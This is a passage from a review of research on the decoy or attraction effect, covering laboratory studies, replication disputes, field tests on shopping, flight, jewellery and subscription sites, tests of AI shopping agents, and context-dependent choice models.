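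Other accounts rely on rules of thumb. Ariely and Wallsten (1995), in *Seeking subjective dominance in multidimensional space*, propose that people actively look for an option that beats another outright, because this simplifies the task. Huber and colleagues also consider pairwise comparisons. Suppose a traveler compares two flights at random, keeps the winner and compares it with the third, and that the slow flight has an even chance against either of the others. The quick flight then wins 58% of the time instead of 50%, because the decoy sometimes eliminates the slow flight and then loses to the quick one. But under this rule, travelers would choose the decoy 8% of the time, more often than the students did.

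### Time to compare, and time to reconsider

Time pressure helps to tell these accounts apart, because hurrying people should strengthen the effect if it is a snap reaction and weaken it if it builds up from a series of comparisons. *Testing the effect of time pressure on asymmetric dominance and compromise decoys* (Pettibone, 2012) used four levels of time pressure, and its results generally supported the prediction that hurrying weakens the effect, for compromise as well as attraction.

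The attraction effect grows with time only up to a point, however. In *Fast then Slow*, a report of two laboratory experiments, participants had an incentive to choose quickly but could revise their choice afterwards. The effect first rose and then fell, and with time and incentives participants reverted almost entirely to choices that the decoy didn't influence. People seem to need a moment to notice that one option beats another, and somewhat longer to realize that this is irrelevant to how the better option compares with the competitor.

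Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a leading model of this process in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*. In the model, preference builds up from comparisons between pairs of options. Comparisons between similar options count for more, so the target gains extra preference from beating the decoy. The original model uses only attribute values, so it can't predict whether the effect depends on how a page presents the options. Hasan and colleagues suggest extending it so that pairs of options displayed close together get more attention.

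### When the decoy hurts its neighbor

Decoys can also reduce the target's share, which researchers call the repulsion effect. Frederick and colleagues let people taste cherry and grape Kool-Aid, and gave some a third cup of grape mixed at half strength. Normal grape was chosen by 39% of people offered the weak drink and 53% of those who weren't, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

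An inferior option may make a better option that resembles it less appealing. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, give the example of a white shirt next to two blue ones, one worse than the other. A shopper may think of the blue shirts as a single category and hold the worse one's faults against the better one. Frederick and colleagues mention a similar thought experiment, in which mediocre French food puts people off excellent French food.

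*Factors that promote the repulsion effect in preferential choice* proposes a different mechanism, which can operate even when options are described only by numbers. If the target's strong attribute has an extreme value, people may classify it as "good" and turn to the other attribute, on which the competitor is better. Suppose the target and the decoy are both nonstop flights that take a fraction of the competitor's time. Travelers may decide that both are fast, stop thinking about speed, and notice that the competitor is much cheaper.

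When a recommender places a poor item beside a similar good one, the resemblance can pull their perceived values together (tainting) or push them apart (contrast). Because similarity can produce either effect, designers can't count on getting the one they want.

### Numbers or pictures?

By 2014, dozens of studies had reported the attraction effect. Frederick and colleagues noticed that most of them described products with a small table of numbers, which is not how people usually encounter a television or a drink. They ran 38 studies, and in several of them offered the same choices with one attribute shown as either a number or a picture. For the gambles, the picture was a wheel with the chance of winning shaded in. For the televisions, it was a photo whose sharpness depended on the set's picture quality.

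| Target | Share without and with decoy, numbers | Share without and with decoy, pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 28% chance of winning $516 | 14% → 28% | 24% → 26% |
| 28% chance of winning $33 | 21% → 37% | 34% → 35% |
| $350 television | 33% → 57% | 53% → 35% |

In 27 of the studies, people could see, taste or touch at least one attribute, such as the flavor of a jelly bean or the view from an apartment. None of these showed a significant attraction effect, and one, on bottled water, showed a significant repulsion effect. Frederick and colleagues also failed to reproduce several well-known results. In one of these, from Dan Ariely's book *Predictably Irrational*, a decoy had raised the target's share from 32% to 84%.

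When Frederick and colleagues repeated the television study with about 4,000 web users, even the numerical version showed no attraction effect in the raw data. Of those who saw numbers and a decoy, 16% chose the decoy, and adding it barely changed the target's share, from 29% to 28%. The effect appeared only after they assumed that people who chose the decoy were answering at random and removed a matching number of choices from the other options. After this adjustment, adding the decoy raised the target's share from 10% to 23%.

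Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, tried 91 times to produce the attraction effect, using 23 kinds of product and 73 sets of options. They found 11 reliable effects, or 12%. That is more than the roughly two to five expected by chance, but significantly fewer than studies of that size should have found if the effect were general. With pictures or meaningful verbal descriptions, the effect appeared no more often than chance would predict.

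### The replies

Huber, Payne and Puto replied in 2014 that a decoy will have little influence on people who already clearly prefer one of the main options. They added that, for a decoy to work, people must notice that the target dominates it and must not see it as a serious rival to the target. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) quote the first point and treat it as a limitation of the whole literature, which had tested only people who were close to indifferent.

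Simonson makes a similar argument more sharply in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*. Simonson argues that the effect often fails to appear because other influences on a choice usually matter more than a decoy, but that it does appear in well-designed studies, and in reality, where price is one of the attributes. Simonson also argues that Frederick and colleagues should have replicated the earlier studies more accurately, and that Yang and Lynn in most cases did not properly test the effect.

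The figures from Frederick and colleagues partly support these objections. When they added a slightly worse hotel room at the same price as a very nice one, 13% of people chose it, so many evidently didn't think it was worse, which makes it a poor decoy. But they also offered apples and oranges with a moldy orange or a bruised apple, which at most 1% chose. People noticed the dominance, and the target's share still moved by no more than a percentage point. Perhaps people know whether they like apples better than oranges, as Huber, Payne and Puto would say. If so, the effect is missing from many everyday choices.

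The attraction effect can't strictly require numbers, since researchers have reported it in honeybees, hummingbirds and even slime molds. Brendl and colleagues propose a better distinction, between pictures that show magnitudes and pictures that show qualities. People can compare magnitudes, such as the size of a bottle, much as they compare numbers, but qualities such as color or shape have no scale.

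In one experiment, about 1,500 people saw photos of a big and a small bottle of olive oil and learned that bigger bottles cost more. The decoy was a bottle of the same size as one of the two but only partly full. Without a decoy, 42.5% chose the big bottle, and 69.9% did when a big decoy was added. The small bottle's share rose from 57.5% to 80.1% with a small decoy. The effect persisted when the experimenters added price tags or moved the decoy away from the full bottle of the same size, and it also appeared in other experiments with seating charts and photo prints.

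The result reversed for qualities. Adding a logo with badly spaced letters lowered the share of a well-spaced logo in the same typeface from 55% to 46%, and adding a misshapen arrow sign lowered the share of a normal sign in similar colors from 40.3% to 31.5%. Almost nobody chose the flawed versions, so people switching to them doesn't explain the drops. Thousands of people took part, and the researchers had registered their predictions in advance, which makes this the most convincing resolution of the dispute so far. It doesn't settle every case, because Frederick and colleagues' shaded wheels also showed a magnitude and produced no effect.

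Hasan and colleagues then ran a large test whose plan the journal had accepted before they collected any data. The 2,293 participants chose among apartments, laptops, highlighters and other goods, displayed as numbers or bar graphs in 24 arrangements. In 23 of the arrangements, people who saw a decoy chose the target significantly more often than the competitor, typically about 1.5 times as often. The effect was weaker with bar graphs than with numbers, and weakest when the competitor stood between the target and the decoy. It made no difference whether each product occupied a row or a column. The effect was significant in 20 of the 24 arrangements for two products that had shown strong effects in an earlier study, but in 11 for three products with new values, so the choice of products inflated the overall result.

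This test doesn't measure whether a decoy raises the target's share above what it would have been without one. Trueblood and colleagues (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, define the attraction effect similarly, by comparing an option's share when the decoy favors it with its share when the decoy favors its rival. Suppose two options split choices evenly, and adding a decoy leaves 45% for the target, 35% for the competitor and 20% for the decoy. The target now beats its competitor, but its share has fallen from 50% to 45%, so regularity still holds. Castillo, who tested for both kinds of effect in one experiment, points out that researchers have used one name for two findings with different implications. A seller who earns the same from every item cares only about total sales, but one who earns more from the target also cares how it does against its competitor.

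### Which recommendation pages meet the conditions

Laboratory evidence suggests that a decoy works when people can see at a glance that the target is better than the decoy, when they have no strong preference between the target and the competitor, and when hardly anyone wants the decoy itself. The attributes need to be numbers or visible magnitudes, and everyone has to agree on whether higher or lower is better.

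Travel search comes closest to the two-attribute choices used in decoy experiments. Each flight has a numerical price and duration, and nearly everyone wants both to be lower. Specification tables for laptops or phones are also close, especially when they put similar models side by side, but they usually list far more than two attributes. Huber and colleagues expected that more options and more attributes would make dominance harder to recognize.

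An ordinary product card shows a price, an average rating and a photo. One card can dominate another on price and rating, for instance when two sellers offer the same kettle and the one with the worse rating charges more. But in categories where ratings cluster between 4.3 and 4.6 stars, shoppers may not treat a small difference as meaningful. The photo is a bigger problem for clothes, furniture or hotel rooms, because it shows qualities that matter more to most people than a tenth of a star, and a poor item that looks like the target could repel buyers from it. For a bottle of detergent, the photo shows a size, and the olive oil experiments suggest that a decoy could work even for a product like this.

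Video, music and news pages mostly don't meet the conditions for this effect. Thumbnails and titles have no common scale that would show one item is better than another in every respect. Video length can be measured, but people don't agree that longer is better.

A decoy's position also matters. In the experiments, all the options were visible together, but a slate of 20 products may stretch over several screens, and a decoy three screens below its target will have little effect. Items at the top of a ranked list have similar predicted scores, so some shoppers will be nearly indifferent between them, which favors decoys. Other shoppers will have a strong preference that the model has missed.

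The results on timing imply that decoys may affect clicks more than purchases. People click on a product within seconds and with little effort, but they often take longer to decide what to buy, and in the laboratory that extra time removed most of the decoy effect.

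## Do decoys work on real platforms?

Customers on a real platform spend their own money, can put off the decision or leave for another site, and may face dozens of options, most of which they never look at. Few researchers have tested decoys under these conditions. Rafai, Babutsidze and colleagues (2022) knew of only one earlier field test with paying customers when they wrote *No Evidence of Attraction Effect Among Recommended Options*. In that test, researchers stocked a local grocery store with poor-value baked beans, some in damaged cans. Another paper, which reported field experiments on hand hygiene in a food factory, was retracted because of anomalies in the data.

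### Decoys that nobody planned

A shop can have decoys without designing any, because when a page lists many similar products from different sellers, some will be worse than a neighbor on every listed attribute by chance. In *Decoy Effect of Recommendation Systems on Real E-commerce Websites*, Mo, Matsumoto and colleagues measured how often this happens. They searched for "monitor" on amazon.jp, amazon.au and the Chinese site jd.com every day for 30 days in the winter of 2021–22. Each time, they saved the top 100 results with attributes such as price, resolution and refresh rate, and counted the rows in which one monitor was a decoy for another.

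| Site | Monitors per row | Rows in the top 100 | Average rows with a decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| amazon.jp | 4 | 25 | 4.6 |
| amazon.au | 4 | 25 | 4.7 |
| jd.com | 5 | 20 | 11.4 |

Almost a fifth of the rows on the Amazon sites contained a decoy, as did more than half of those on JD. Part of the difference comes from row length, because there are 30 ways to choose a decoy and a pair for it to influence from a row of five items, but only 12 from a row of four. Mo and colleagues stress that their counts are not evidence that any of the shops placed decoys on purpose.

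The analysis looked at rows because shoppers seem to compare products that stand side by side. When 27 students browsed the three sites for a monitor, between 11% and 14% of their consecutive clicks fell in the same row. Random clicking across the three pages of results would have produced 2% to 3%. Some of that gap arises because people tend to stay on one page, but the rate was still at least 1.55 times what random clicking within a single page would produce.

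To test whether these decoys influenced people, Mo and colleagues built copies of the sites and asked 20 other students to pick the most interesting monitor in each row. In one version, an ordinary monitor replaced each decoy. When decoys were present, they received about 6% of choices. On the copy of amazon.jp, replacing the decoys cut the average selection rate of targets by 0.249 and that of competitors by 0.115. On the other two copies, targets lost about 5 and 4 times as much as competitors.

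This is weak evidence of an attraction effect. Every student saw the version without decoys first, so practice or memory could account for part of the difference. The decoy's replacement was also a normal product that some students wanted, so it would have taken choices from its neighbors even if the decoy had no influence. A better test would vary the order and, for some students, leave the slot empty or fill it with something irrelevant.

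Search results can also contain accidental decoys, such as a thin article listed near a thorough one on the same subject. In *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for them in three sets of logs covering 2,685 queries from search-task studies. They counted one result as a decoy for another, the target, if the two had very similar text and appeared within five places of each other, and assessors had rated the decoy at least two grades less relevant. They compared clicks on targets with clicks on similar results that had no decoy nearby.

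| Dataset | Click rate with a decoy | Click rate without | Change in odds of a click after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| THUIR2016 | 13.9% | 13.9% | +44% |
| THU-KDD | 22.7% | 20.7% | +24% |
| THUIR2018 | 30.6% | 17.5% | +141% |

The last column adjusts for the result's position, the task and the person searching. The raw difference was significant only in the third dataset, but all three adjusted differences were. The adjustment matters because targets and controls tended to appear at different places on the page. (Chen, Sakai and colleagues (2023), in *Decoy Effect in Search Interaction*, a pilot for this study, describe the first figure as a 36.3% higher likelihood of a click. The underlying coefficient of 0.363 is in log-odds, which means 44% higher odds. At a base rate of 13.9%, that would raise the chance of a click to about 18.8%, so the pilot's reading happens to come out about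 right.)

However, the regression didn't include relevance, which could differ between targets and controls. A target had to be at least two grades more relevant than its decoy, so no target could come from the bottom two grades. A control only had to be within two grades of a target, so it could be much less relevant. People may therefore have clicked on targets more often because the targets were better results, whether or not a decoy was present.

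In the third dataset, the decoy's apparent effect on clicks was large for the three easier tasks and close to zero for the three harder ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that harder tasks make people think more carefully, which protects them from the decoy. This is plausible, but with only six tasks, any other difference between the two groups could also be responsible. People who knew little about a topic gave targets higher usefulness ratings when a decoy was present, though their clicks didn't differ significantly from those of better-informed searchers.

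### What diamond sales suggest

Diamonds suit decoys unusually well because sellers describe each stone by its weight and by grades for qualities such as color and clarity. A shopper can therefore see when one diamond dominates another, meaning that it is better on every grade and costs less. *Profiting from the Decoy Effect* analyzes sales at a leading online jewelry retailer. Its model estimates each diamond's sale hazard, the chance that it sells on a given day if it hasn't sold already. This hazard can rise when shoppers notice that the diamond dominates another.

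According to the model, shoppers notice dominance only 11% to 25% of the time. When they do, the better diamond's sale hazard becomes 1.8 to 3.2 times as high. In the model, the effect increases the retailer's gross profit by 14.3%.

These two ranges imply a much smaller average effect than the multipliers alone suggest. If 11% of shoppers notice and their hazard is 1.8 times as high, the overall hazard rises by about 9%. If 25% notice and their hazard is 3.2 times as high, it rises by 55%. The true average should lie between these figures, depending on which rates of noticing go with which multipliers.

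Both quantities come from fitting the model to sales data, not from randomly assigning decoys or observing whether shoppers noticed them. The main worry is that a diamond that dominates others is, almost by definition, a good buy, and good buys sell quickly whether or not a worse stone is listed nearby. The model has to separate the decoy's effect from that of the low price, and its estimate of the decoy's effect may also include the effect of anything attractive that buyers can see but the model omits. The profit figure is best read as an estimate of what decoys might be worth to this retailer, since no experiment compared its profits with and without them.

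### A worse flight in the recommendations

Rafai and colleagues ran the largest direct experiment, on a website that collects flights from airlines and travel agencies. The site recommends the cheapest flight and the fastest flight above its list of results. During two periods in 2019, some users saw a third recommendation, labeled "Featured", which was a decoy for one of the other two.

Suppose the cheapest flight costs $300 and takes 14 hours, and the fastest costs $500 and takes 8 hours. A flight at $520 and 9 hours would be a decoy for the fastest, and one at $350 and 15 hours would be a decoy for the cheapest. The system could only use flights that were actually on sale. If several qualified, it took the one whose departure time was closest to that of the flight it was meant to promote, so that people wouldn't choose the decoy for its schedule. If decoys for both flights were available,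 it chose between them at random.

A decoy was available in 146,851 searches, made by 44,255 users (the researchers counted each web browser as one user). Of users who saw two recommendations, 16.92% selected at least one flight anywhere on the site, compared with 17.26% of those who also saw a decoy. The share who selected the cheapest or fastest recommended flight was 5.04% without a decoy and 5.15% with one. Neither difference was close to statistically significant.

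The paper is inconsistent about the direction of these differences. The figures above follow its text, but the overall rows of its results table give the higher rates to the users who saw no decoy. The text is probably right about the share who selected any flight, because when Rafai and colleagues split the searches by time before departure, that share was slightly higher with a decoy in both halves. The paper also gives overall rates of 17.78% and 5.39%. Both are higher than the corresponding rates in either group, which is impossible if all the figures count the same users. The effect was still small, but the second decimal place of these figures deserves little trust.

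The closest match to a laboratory test compares the target with its competitor. Where either recommended flight could have been the target, 2.03% of users selected the target and 2.08% the competitor, or the other way round, since the text and the table disagree here too. Based on the reported statistics, the margin of error on this difference is about 0.36 percentage points. That rules out the ratio of 1.5 to 1 that Hasan and colleagues typically found in their laboratory test, which would have produced a gap of about 0.8 points, but people could still be choosing the target 15% more often than its competitor.

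Rafai and colleagues also report Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The factors favor "no effect" by between 39 to 1 and 66 to 1. However, the alternative hypothesis allows for effects dozens of times larger than a change in a recommendation panel is likely to produce. The factors are therefore strong evidence against a large effect but weaker evidence against a small one.

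Rafai and colleagues found almost nothing when they broke the data down by number of flights, price, device and similarity between the two recommended flights. The exception was the half of searches made more than 28 days before departure, in which 2.26% of users selected the target and 1.72% the competitor. The researchers decline to interpret this difference. With a dozen such comparisons, there is nearly an even chance that at least one will pass the usual significance threshold by luck.

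The manipulation was also weaker than in a laboratory test, because the decoy was already in everyone's list and the experiment only moved it into the recommendations. The average search returned about 38 flights, so most users probably wouldn't have noticed the decoy in the list, but some may have. The researchers could see when someone clicked through to a seller, but not whether that person bought a ticket. They also couldn't invent a decoy with an ideal price and duration, as laboratory researchers can. Most recommenders have the same limitation, because they choose among existing products and don't set their prices.

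### A subscription plan that offers nothing extra

Sellers who set their own prices can create their own decoys. On pixivFANBOX, a Japanese site, fans pay a monthly fee to artists and other creators, who set the price and contents of their plans. A creator with a 300-yen plan and a better 500-yen plan might add a decoy that costs 1,000 yen but has the same rewards as the 500-yen plan. *Empirical Validation of the Attraction Effect Using Randomized Field Experiments* (Kato, Hashimoto and Hoshino, 2024) studied how such decoys affect sales.

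Kato and colleagues first compared creators who had added a decoy plan on their own in the summer of 2021 with creators who hadn't. Log sales grew by 0.634 more for those who had added one. They describe this as a 0.6% increase, but it means that sales were multiplied by about 1.9 ($e^{0.634}$) relative to the other creators. However, creators who are gaining fans have more reason to add a plan, so their growth may have led them to add the decoy.

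They also examined 10,000 new subscriptions. The odds that a new subscriber chose the 500-yen type of plan over the cheaper one were 1.7 times as high when the creator offered a decoy. Three months earlier, before those creators added the decoy, there was no significant difference. The effect shrank by about a third with each creator the subscriber had paid that month, which fits the idea that people with more experience of such plans give less attention to a decoy.

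The randomized experiment ran from November 2022 to January 2023. The site emailed 7,584 creators who had two ordinary plans, encouraging them to add a decoy plan, and sent nothing to another 994. In the final sample, about 150 of the emailed creators (4.4%) added a decoy, compared with about four of the others (0.9%).

To estimate the effect of the decoy itself, Kato and colleagues used the email as an instrument. If the email affects sales only by persuading some creators to add a decoy, then dividing the difference in sales between the two groups by the difference in uptake gives the effect on the creators it persuaded:

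$$\text{effect of a decoy} = \frac{\text{difference in average log sales}}{0.044 - 0.009}$$

For creators in the middle half of the sales distribution, the estimate was 5.75, with a standard error of about 2. Because the outcome is the logarithm of sales, this means that a decoy multiplies sales by $e^{5.75}$, or about 314. Kato and colleagues misread it as an increase of about 5.7%. An effect as large as 314-fold is not believable for a redundant subscription plan.

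If uptake was about the same in this middle half as in the whole sample, the estimate of 5.75 implies that average log sales were about $5.75 \times 0.035 = 0.20$ higher among the emailed creators, or roughly 22%. That difference is plausible, but it is far too large to come only from the extra 3.5% of creators who added a decoy. The email may have helped creators who never added one, for example by reminding them to post or to rework their existing plans. The difference may also be partly due to chance, since the control group was small and the other creators showed no clear gain. The estimate was negative for the quarter with the lowest sales.

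The gains also don't look like an attraction effect, which should move subscribers from the cheaper plan to the target and so raise the average payment. In the middle half, the estimated gain came entirely from an increase in the number of supporters, and the estimate for average payment was slightly negative. When Kato and colleagues counted only payments for the two original plans, the average did rise, but the estimate implies that it nearly quadrupled. In the example with plans at 300 and 500 yen, even moving every subscriber to the more expensive plan would raise the average by at most two thirds.

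On a site where people pay to support artists, some fans will want a 1,000-yen plan with no additional rewards because it lets them give more money. The plan is then not really a decoy, and it can raise a creator's income without changing anyone's opinion of the 500-yen plan. The analysis also excludes creators who had no sales before or after the emails. This removed similar proportions of both groups, but subtracting the reported 4,210 exclusions from the original 8,578 creators leaves 4,368, not the final 3,952.

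The experiment shows that an email can persuade a few creators to add a decoy plan. Emailed creators in the middle half also seem to have had higher sales, but the design can't identify why. The experiment doesn't provide a usable estimate of how much a decoy changes sales, whether 5.7% or any other figure.

### Lists that claim to know the shopper

*The Decoy Effect and Recommendation Systems* tested decoys in personalized and non-personalized recommendations in a randomized laboratory experiment. Adding a decoy increased demand for the target when the recommendations were not personalized, as in the classic studies, but reduced it when they were. This may be because shoppers who see a poor product under the heading "Recommended for you" infer that the system can't identify what they want, or isn't designed to, whereas they infer little about a shop from a poor product in its search results.

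The proposed explanation is that people expect personalized recommendations to be reliable, so an obviously inferior item makes them doubt the whole list, including the target. This differs from the tainting described by Brendl and colleagues, in which a flawed item makes products that look like it less appealing. Doubt about the system should affect every item it recommends, even those that don't resemble the decoy.

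Participants in a laboratory study have little history with the recommender. Someone who has used a video or shopping site for years already has an opinion of its recommendations, and a single poor item may change that opinion less. But a site that regularly showed decoys would give its users many chances to notice them. A short live test would measure any additional sales of the target but miss a gradual loss of trust.

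Doubts about reliability probably don't explain the null result for flights, because anyone can check the "Cheapest" and "Fastest" labels against the list. The "Featured" label is vaguer, but it doesn't imply a match with the user's tastes either.

### AI agents as the shoppers

People increasingly ask AI agents to compare and buy products for them. These agents might seem immune to decoys because they can read every price on a page, but they might also have picked up human habits from their training text.

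Researchers have been testing language models on decoys since at least 2023. That year, *Instructed to Bias* repeated Huber and colleagues' 1982 experiment design with models trained to follow instructions, and reported that such training can give models cognitive biases like the decoy effect. Those models are now several generations old.

The clearest result since then comes from *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025), which simulates traffic by having a language model reason about routes on behalf of drivers. One road was slow but toll-free, and a second was faster. Adding a third road that was worse than the second raised the second road's share from 69% to 74% in one scenario and from 55% to 66% in another, although only 1% or 2% of drivers took the new road. These increases violate regularity. A standard traffic model fitted to the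 same choices gave different predictions from the simulation when the new road was inferior, but similar ones when it was a good alternative.

This shows that a language model's choices can follow the decoy pattern even when nobody programs in comparisons between options. But drivers in the simulation choose repeatedly and learn from the results, so a small initial preference can grow, whereas a shopping agent usually buys only once.

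The large recent experiments on AI shoppers mostly offer two products at a time, so most of them can't test decoys, which require a third. They do show that presentation affects AI agents. In *ABxLab*, the testing environment from *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), 17 models made more than 80,000 shopping choices. Short persuasive messages beside a product shifted some choices by more than 50 percentage points, and some models relied almost entirely on the order of the products. When human participants faced the same kinds of choice, the messages shifted their choices by about 10 points and product order had no significant effect. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested 12 models on 140,000 choices between a standard and a premium product. The average model was more than twice as likely to pick the premium product when a sentence framed the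 purchase as a treat or an upgrade as when it framed the purchase as routine. Neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced the effect.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the effect of cues such as "Only a few left in stock" in terms of price. They attached a cue to one of two otherwise matching products, then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, the six kinds of cue looked equally powerful, with models picking the product at least 95% of the time for each. But the price increase needed to cancel a cue's effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. The same method would suit decoys well, since a researcher could raise the target's price until its advantage over the competitor disappeared.

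Buecheler and colleagues also describe how a careless decoy test could mistake a position effect for an attraction effect. If the researcher swaps the order of two products evenly, a model that always picks the first one will choose each product half the time and appear to have no preference. Adding a decoy changes which product comes first, which changes the model's choices.

The conditions from the human experiments can still give some idea of what to expect from AI agents. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, a 2026 study of choices between lotteries, the models tested always chose the clearly better option, in either display order. Display order decided 14% of choices when the options involved a trade-off and 42% when they were designed to be equally good. If the same holds for products, an agent will always notice that a decoy is worse than the target, and whether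 the decoy influences it will depend on how close the target and competitor are in value.

*PriceBench* (2026) compared how 23 models weighed price against quality when booking hotels. Even among the most decisive models, the amount they would pay for the same improvement in review score ranged from $247 to $346. Two hotels that are evenly matched for one model may therefore be far apart for another, so a seller would need different decoys for different agents.

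A specific request from the user, such as "find the cheapest nonstop flight that arrives before noon", should also leave a decoy with little effect on an agent. In *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026), models chose products from pictures of store shelves, and position affected their choices when nothing else guided them. When they had a particular need and only one product met it, the best-performing group of models chose that product on 90% to 96% of shelves, wherever it stood.

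Decoys work on people partly because almost nobody wants them, but AI agents could end up choosing the decoy itself. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) gave five models product choices with one correct answer, along with customer reviews. Reviews of an inferior product more than doubled the probability that the models would pick it, even though the reviews discussed attributes irrelevant to the task. Changing which product the reviews were about shifted the probability by 16.9 percentage points, while changing the reviews from criticism to praise shifted it by only 2.2. An agent may give a worse product extra weight because the page says a lot about it.

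### Why the results differ

Differences in noticing could explain why the diamond and flight results seem to conflict. Suppose that people who notice a decoy choose its target over the competitor by 60 to 40, the ratio typical of the large laboratory test, and that everyone else splits evenly. If 20% of people notice, the share implied by the diamond model, the overall split is only 52 to 48. On the flight site, about 2.14% of users would then have selected the target and 1.97% the competitor. That gap of 0.16 points is less than half the experiment's margin of error, and detecting it reliably would have taken about ten times as many users. The flight experiment is therefore good evidence that laboratory-sized effects don't carry over to a busy website, but it is compatible with a small overall effect produced by the minority who notice.

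Flights may also be harder to compare than diamonds. Itineraries differ in airline, departure time and layovers as well as in price and duration, the two attributes in the formula, so a flight that is worse on both may still be better for someone who can't leave before nine. The more of a product's attributes the platform ignores, the fewer of its supposed decoys will actually be decoys.

Among people who notice a decoy, trust determines the direction of its effect. A worse diamond seems ordinary in a catalog of thousands and makes its neighbor look like a bargain, but in a short personalized list, the same kind of item gives people a reason to doubt the list.

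Outside options weaken a decoy because it can only influence people who choose from the page that contains it. More than four fifths of the flight site's users selected nothing there. Many were probably still looking around, and a traveler who finds the same two flights on another site will see them without the decoy. Rafai and colleagues couldn't observe what people did elsewhere, so they used the time left before departure as a rough proxy, assuming that people who must travel soon have fewer alternatives. The hint of an effect appeared among people who booked early, which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts. On pixivFANBOX, a fan who wants to support a particular artist can't easily get the same thing elsewhere, so decoys ought to have a better chance of working.

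The number of items on a page matters for a similar reason. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026), a theoretical paper, cites several experiments in which effects of this kind shrink as the number of options grows, and its model reproduces the pattern. With more options, the decoy is less likely to be among the few that a person compares, and the target competes with more items that the decoy doesn't make look worse. On the flight site, the length of the list made no detectable difference, possibly because the panel at the top always showed three flights.

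Longer lists also affect AI agents, though possibly for different reasons. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which agents buy from businesses, found that agents made worse choices when they had more search results. Most contacted only a few businesses regardless of how many they could see, and they tended to accept early offers. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated AI shoppers, assuming they have a human-like weakness for decoys. Decoys alone caused consumers almost no harm, but the advantage of the top positions caused a great deal.

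Decoys are therefore most promising on pages, such as those for choosing a subscription plan, that offer two or three clearly priced options with no easy substitute elsewhere. The site in the pixivFANBOX study fits that description. A more informative experiment there would show the additional plan to a random half of each creator's visitors and compare the two halves' choices among the original plans.

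## How can a model learn that items affect one another?

A list-level model needs a rule for how an item's strength depends on its neighbors. An unrestricted model can't predict choices from new slates, so researchers limit how neighbors can affect an item, then check how much of people's behavior the restricted model captures.

### Influences between pairs

Seshadri and colleagues split an item's score on a given slate into the item's own appeal, the effect of each neighbor by itself, the extra effect of each pair of neighbors together, and so on up to the whole slate. Their context-dependent model keeps the own appeal and the single-neighbor effects and sets everything else to zero. It gives each ordered pair of items a number $u_{ij}$, the influence of item $j$ on item $i$. An item's score is the sum of the influences of everything else on the slate, and its strength is the exponential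 of that score:

$$v_i(S) = \exp\Big(\sum_{j \in S,\ j \neq i} u_{ij}\Big)$$

As in the logit model, each item's share is its strength divided by the total. The influences between items also account for an item's own appeal, because making an item more attractive to everyone changes the shares exactly as lowering all its neighbors' scores by the same amount would.

In the earlier example, a slow flight costs $200 and a quick one costs $400. Suppose neither influences the other, so each has a score of 0, a strength of 1 and half the choices. The site then adds the decoy, which is as fast as the quick flight but costs $450. The decoy raises the quick flight's score by 1 and doesn't change the slow flight's score. The decoy's own score is −2, because it looks like a bad deal next to the quick flight.

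| Flight | Share before | Score with decoy | Strength with decoy | Share with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick (target) | 50% | 1 | 2.72 | 70.5% |
| Slow (competitor) | 50% | 0 | 1 | 25.9% |
| Decoy | – | −2 | 0.14 | 3.5% |

The quick flight gains 20 points when an option that hardly anyone books is added, which violates regularity. If the slow flight has no influence on the decoy, the model also predicts that people offered only the slow flight and the decoy would split evenly. This is sensible because paying $450 for the faster trip is a reasonable choice when nobody offers it for $400.

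The model can represent much stranger behavior. Seshadri and colleagues give a case in which an option loses one-on-one to each of two rivals about 8 to 1, but wins 80% of the time when both are present. Because the model is this flexible, it could also learn reversals that are due to chance in a small dataset.

The number of parameters is $n(n-1)-1$, which is 379 for 20 items but almost a trillion for a catalog of a million. Seshadri and colleagues therefore also propose a low-rank version. It describes each item with two lists of $r$ numbers, one for how the item responds to neighbors and one for how it affects them. To calculate one item's influence on another, the model multiplies the first item's effect list by the second item's response list, entry by entry, and adds the results. This takes $2nr$ parameters, or 20 million for a million items with ten numbers per list. Influences don't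 have to be symmetric, so a camera can make a bag more appealing while the bag does little for the camera. Influences can also be positive, which the determinant method doesn't allow.

The ordinary logit model is the special case of the context-dependent model in which each item has the same influence on all its neighbors. Researchers can fit both models to the same choices and test whether the context-dependent one improves the fit by more than its extra parameters would by chance. In simulations with six items, this test wrongly rejected IIA less than 5% of the time, as it should. With the unrestricted model, the same test wrongly rejected IIA far too often.

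In surveys of 5,029 commutes and 3,157 shopping trips around San Francisco, the test clearly rejected IIA ($p = 10^{-7}$). The low-rank model also predicted held-out choices better than both the logit model and mixtures of logit models for groups with different tastes. The comparison with mixtures matters more, because differences in taste can cause violations of IIA even if nobody responds to context.

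Seshadri and colleagues' other test used 3,355 sets of three nature photos, from which people picked the photo least like the other two. A beach is the odd one out when shown with two mountains but not with a mountain and another beach, so IIA can't hold. The low-rank model again did best, and it learned that most photos make similar ones less likely to be picked. This confirms that the model can find context effects where they must exist, but it provides little evidence about shopping.

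### When the page changes what people care about

A model that learns numbers for each item has nothing to say about a hotel that opened yesterday. Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, work with features such as price and star rating instead. In an ordinary logit model with features, an item's score is a weighted sum of its features. Here the weights shift with the average features of the slate, $\bar{x}_S$:

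$$\text{score}_i = (\theta + A\,\bar{x}_S)\cdot x_i$$

The list $\theta$ contains the usual weights. Each entry of the table $A$ is how much the weight on one feature changes when the slate's average of the same or another feature rises by one unit.

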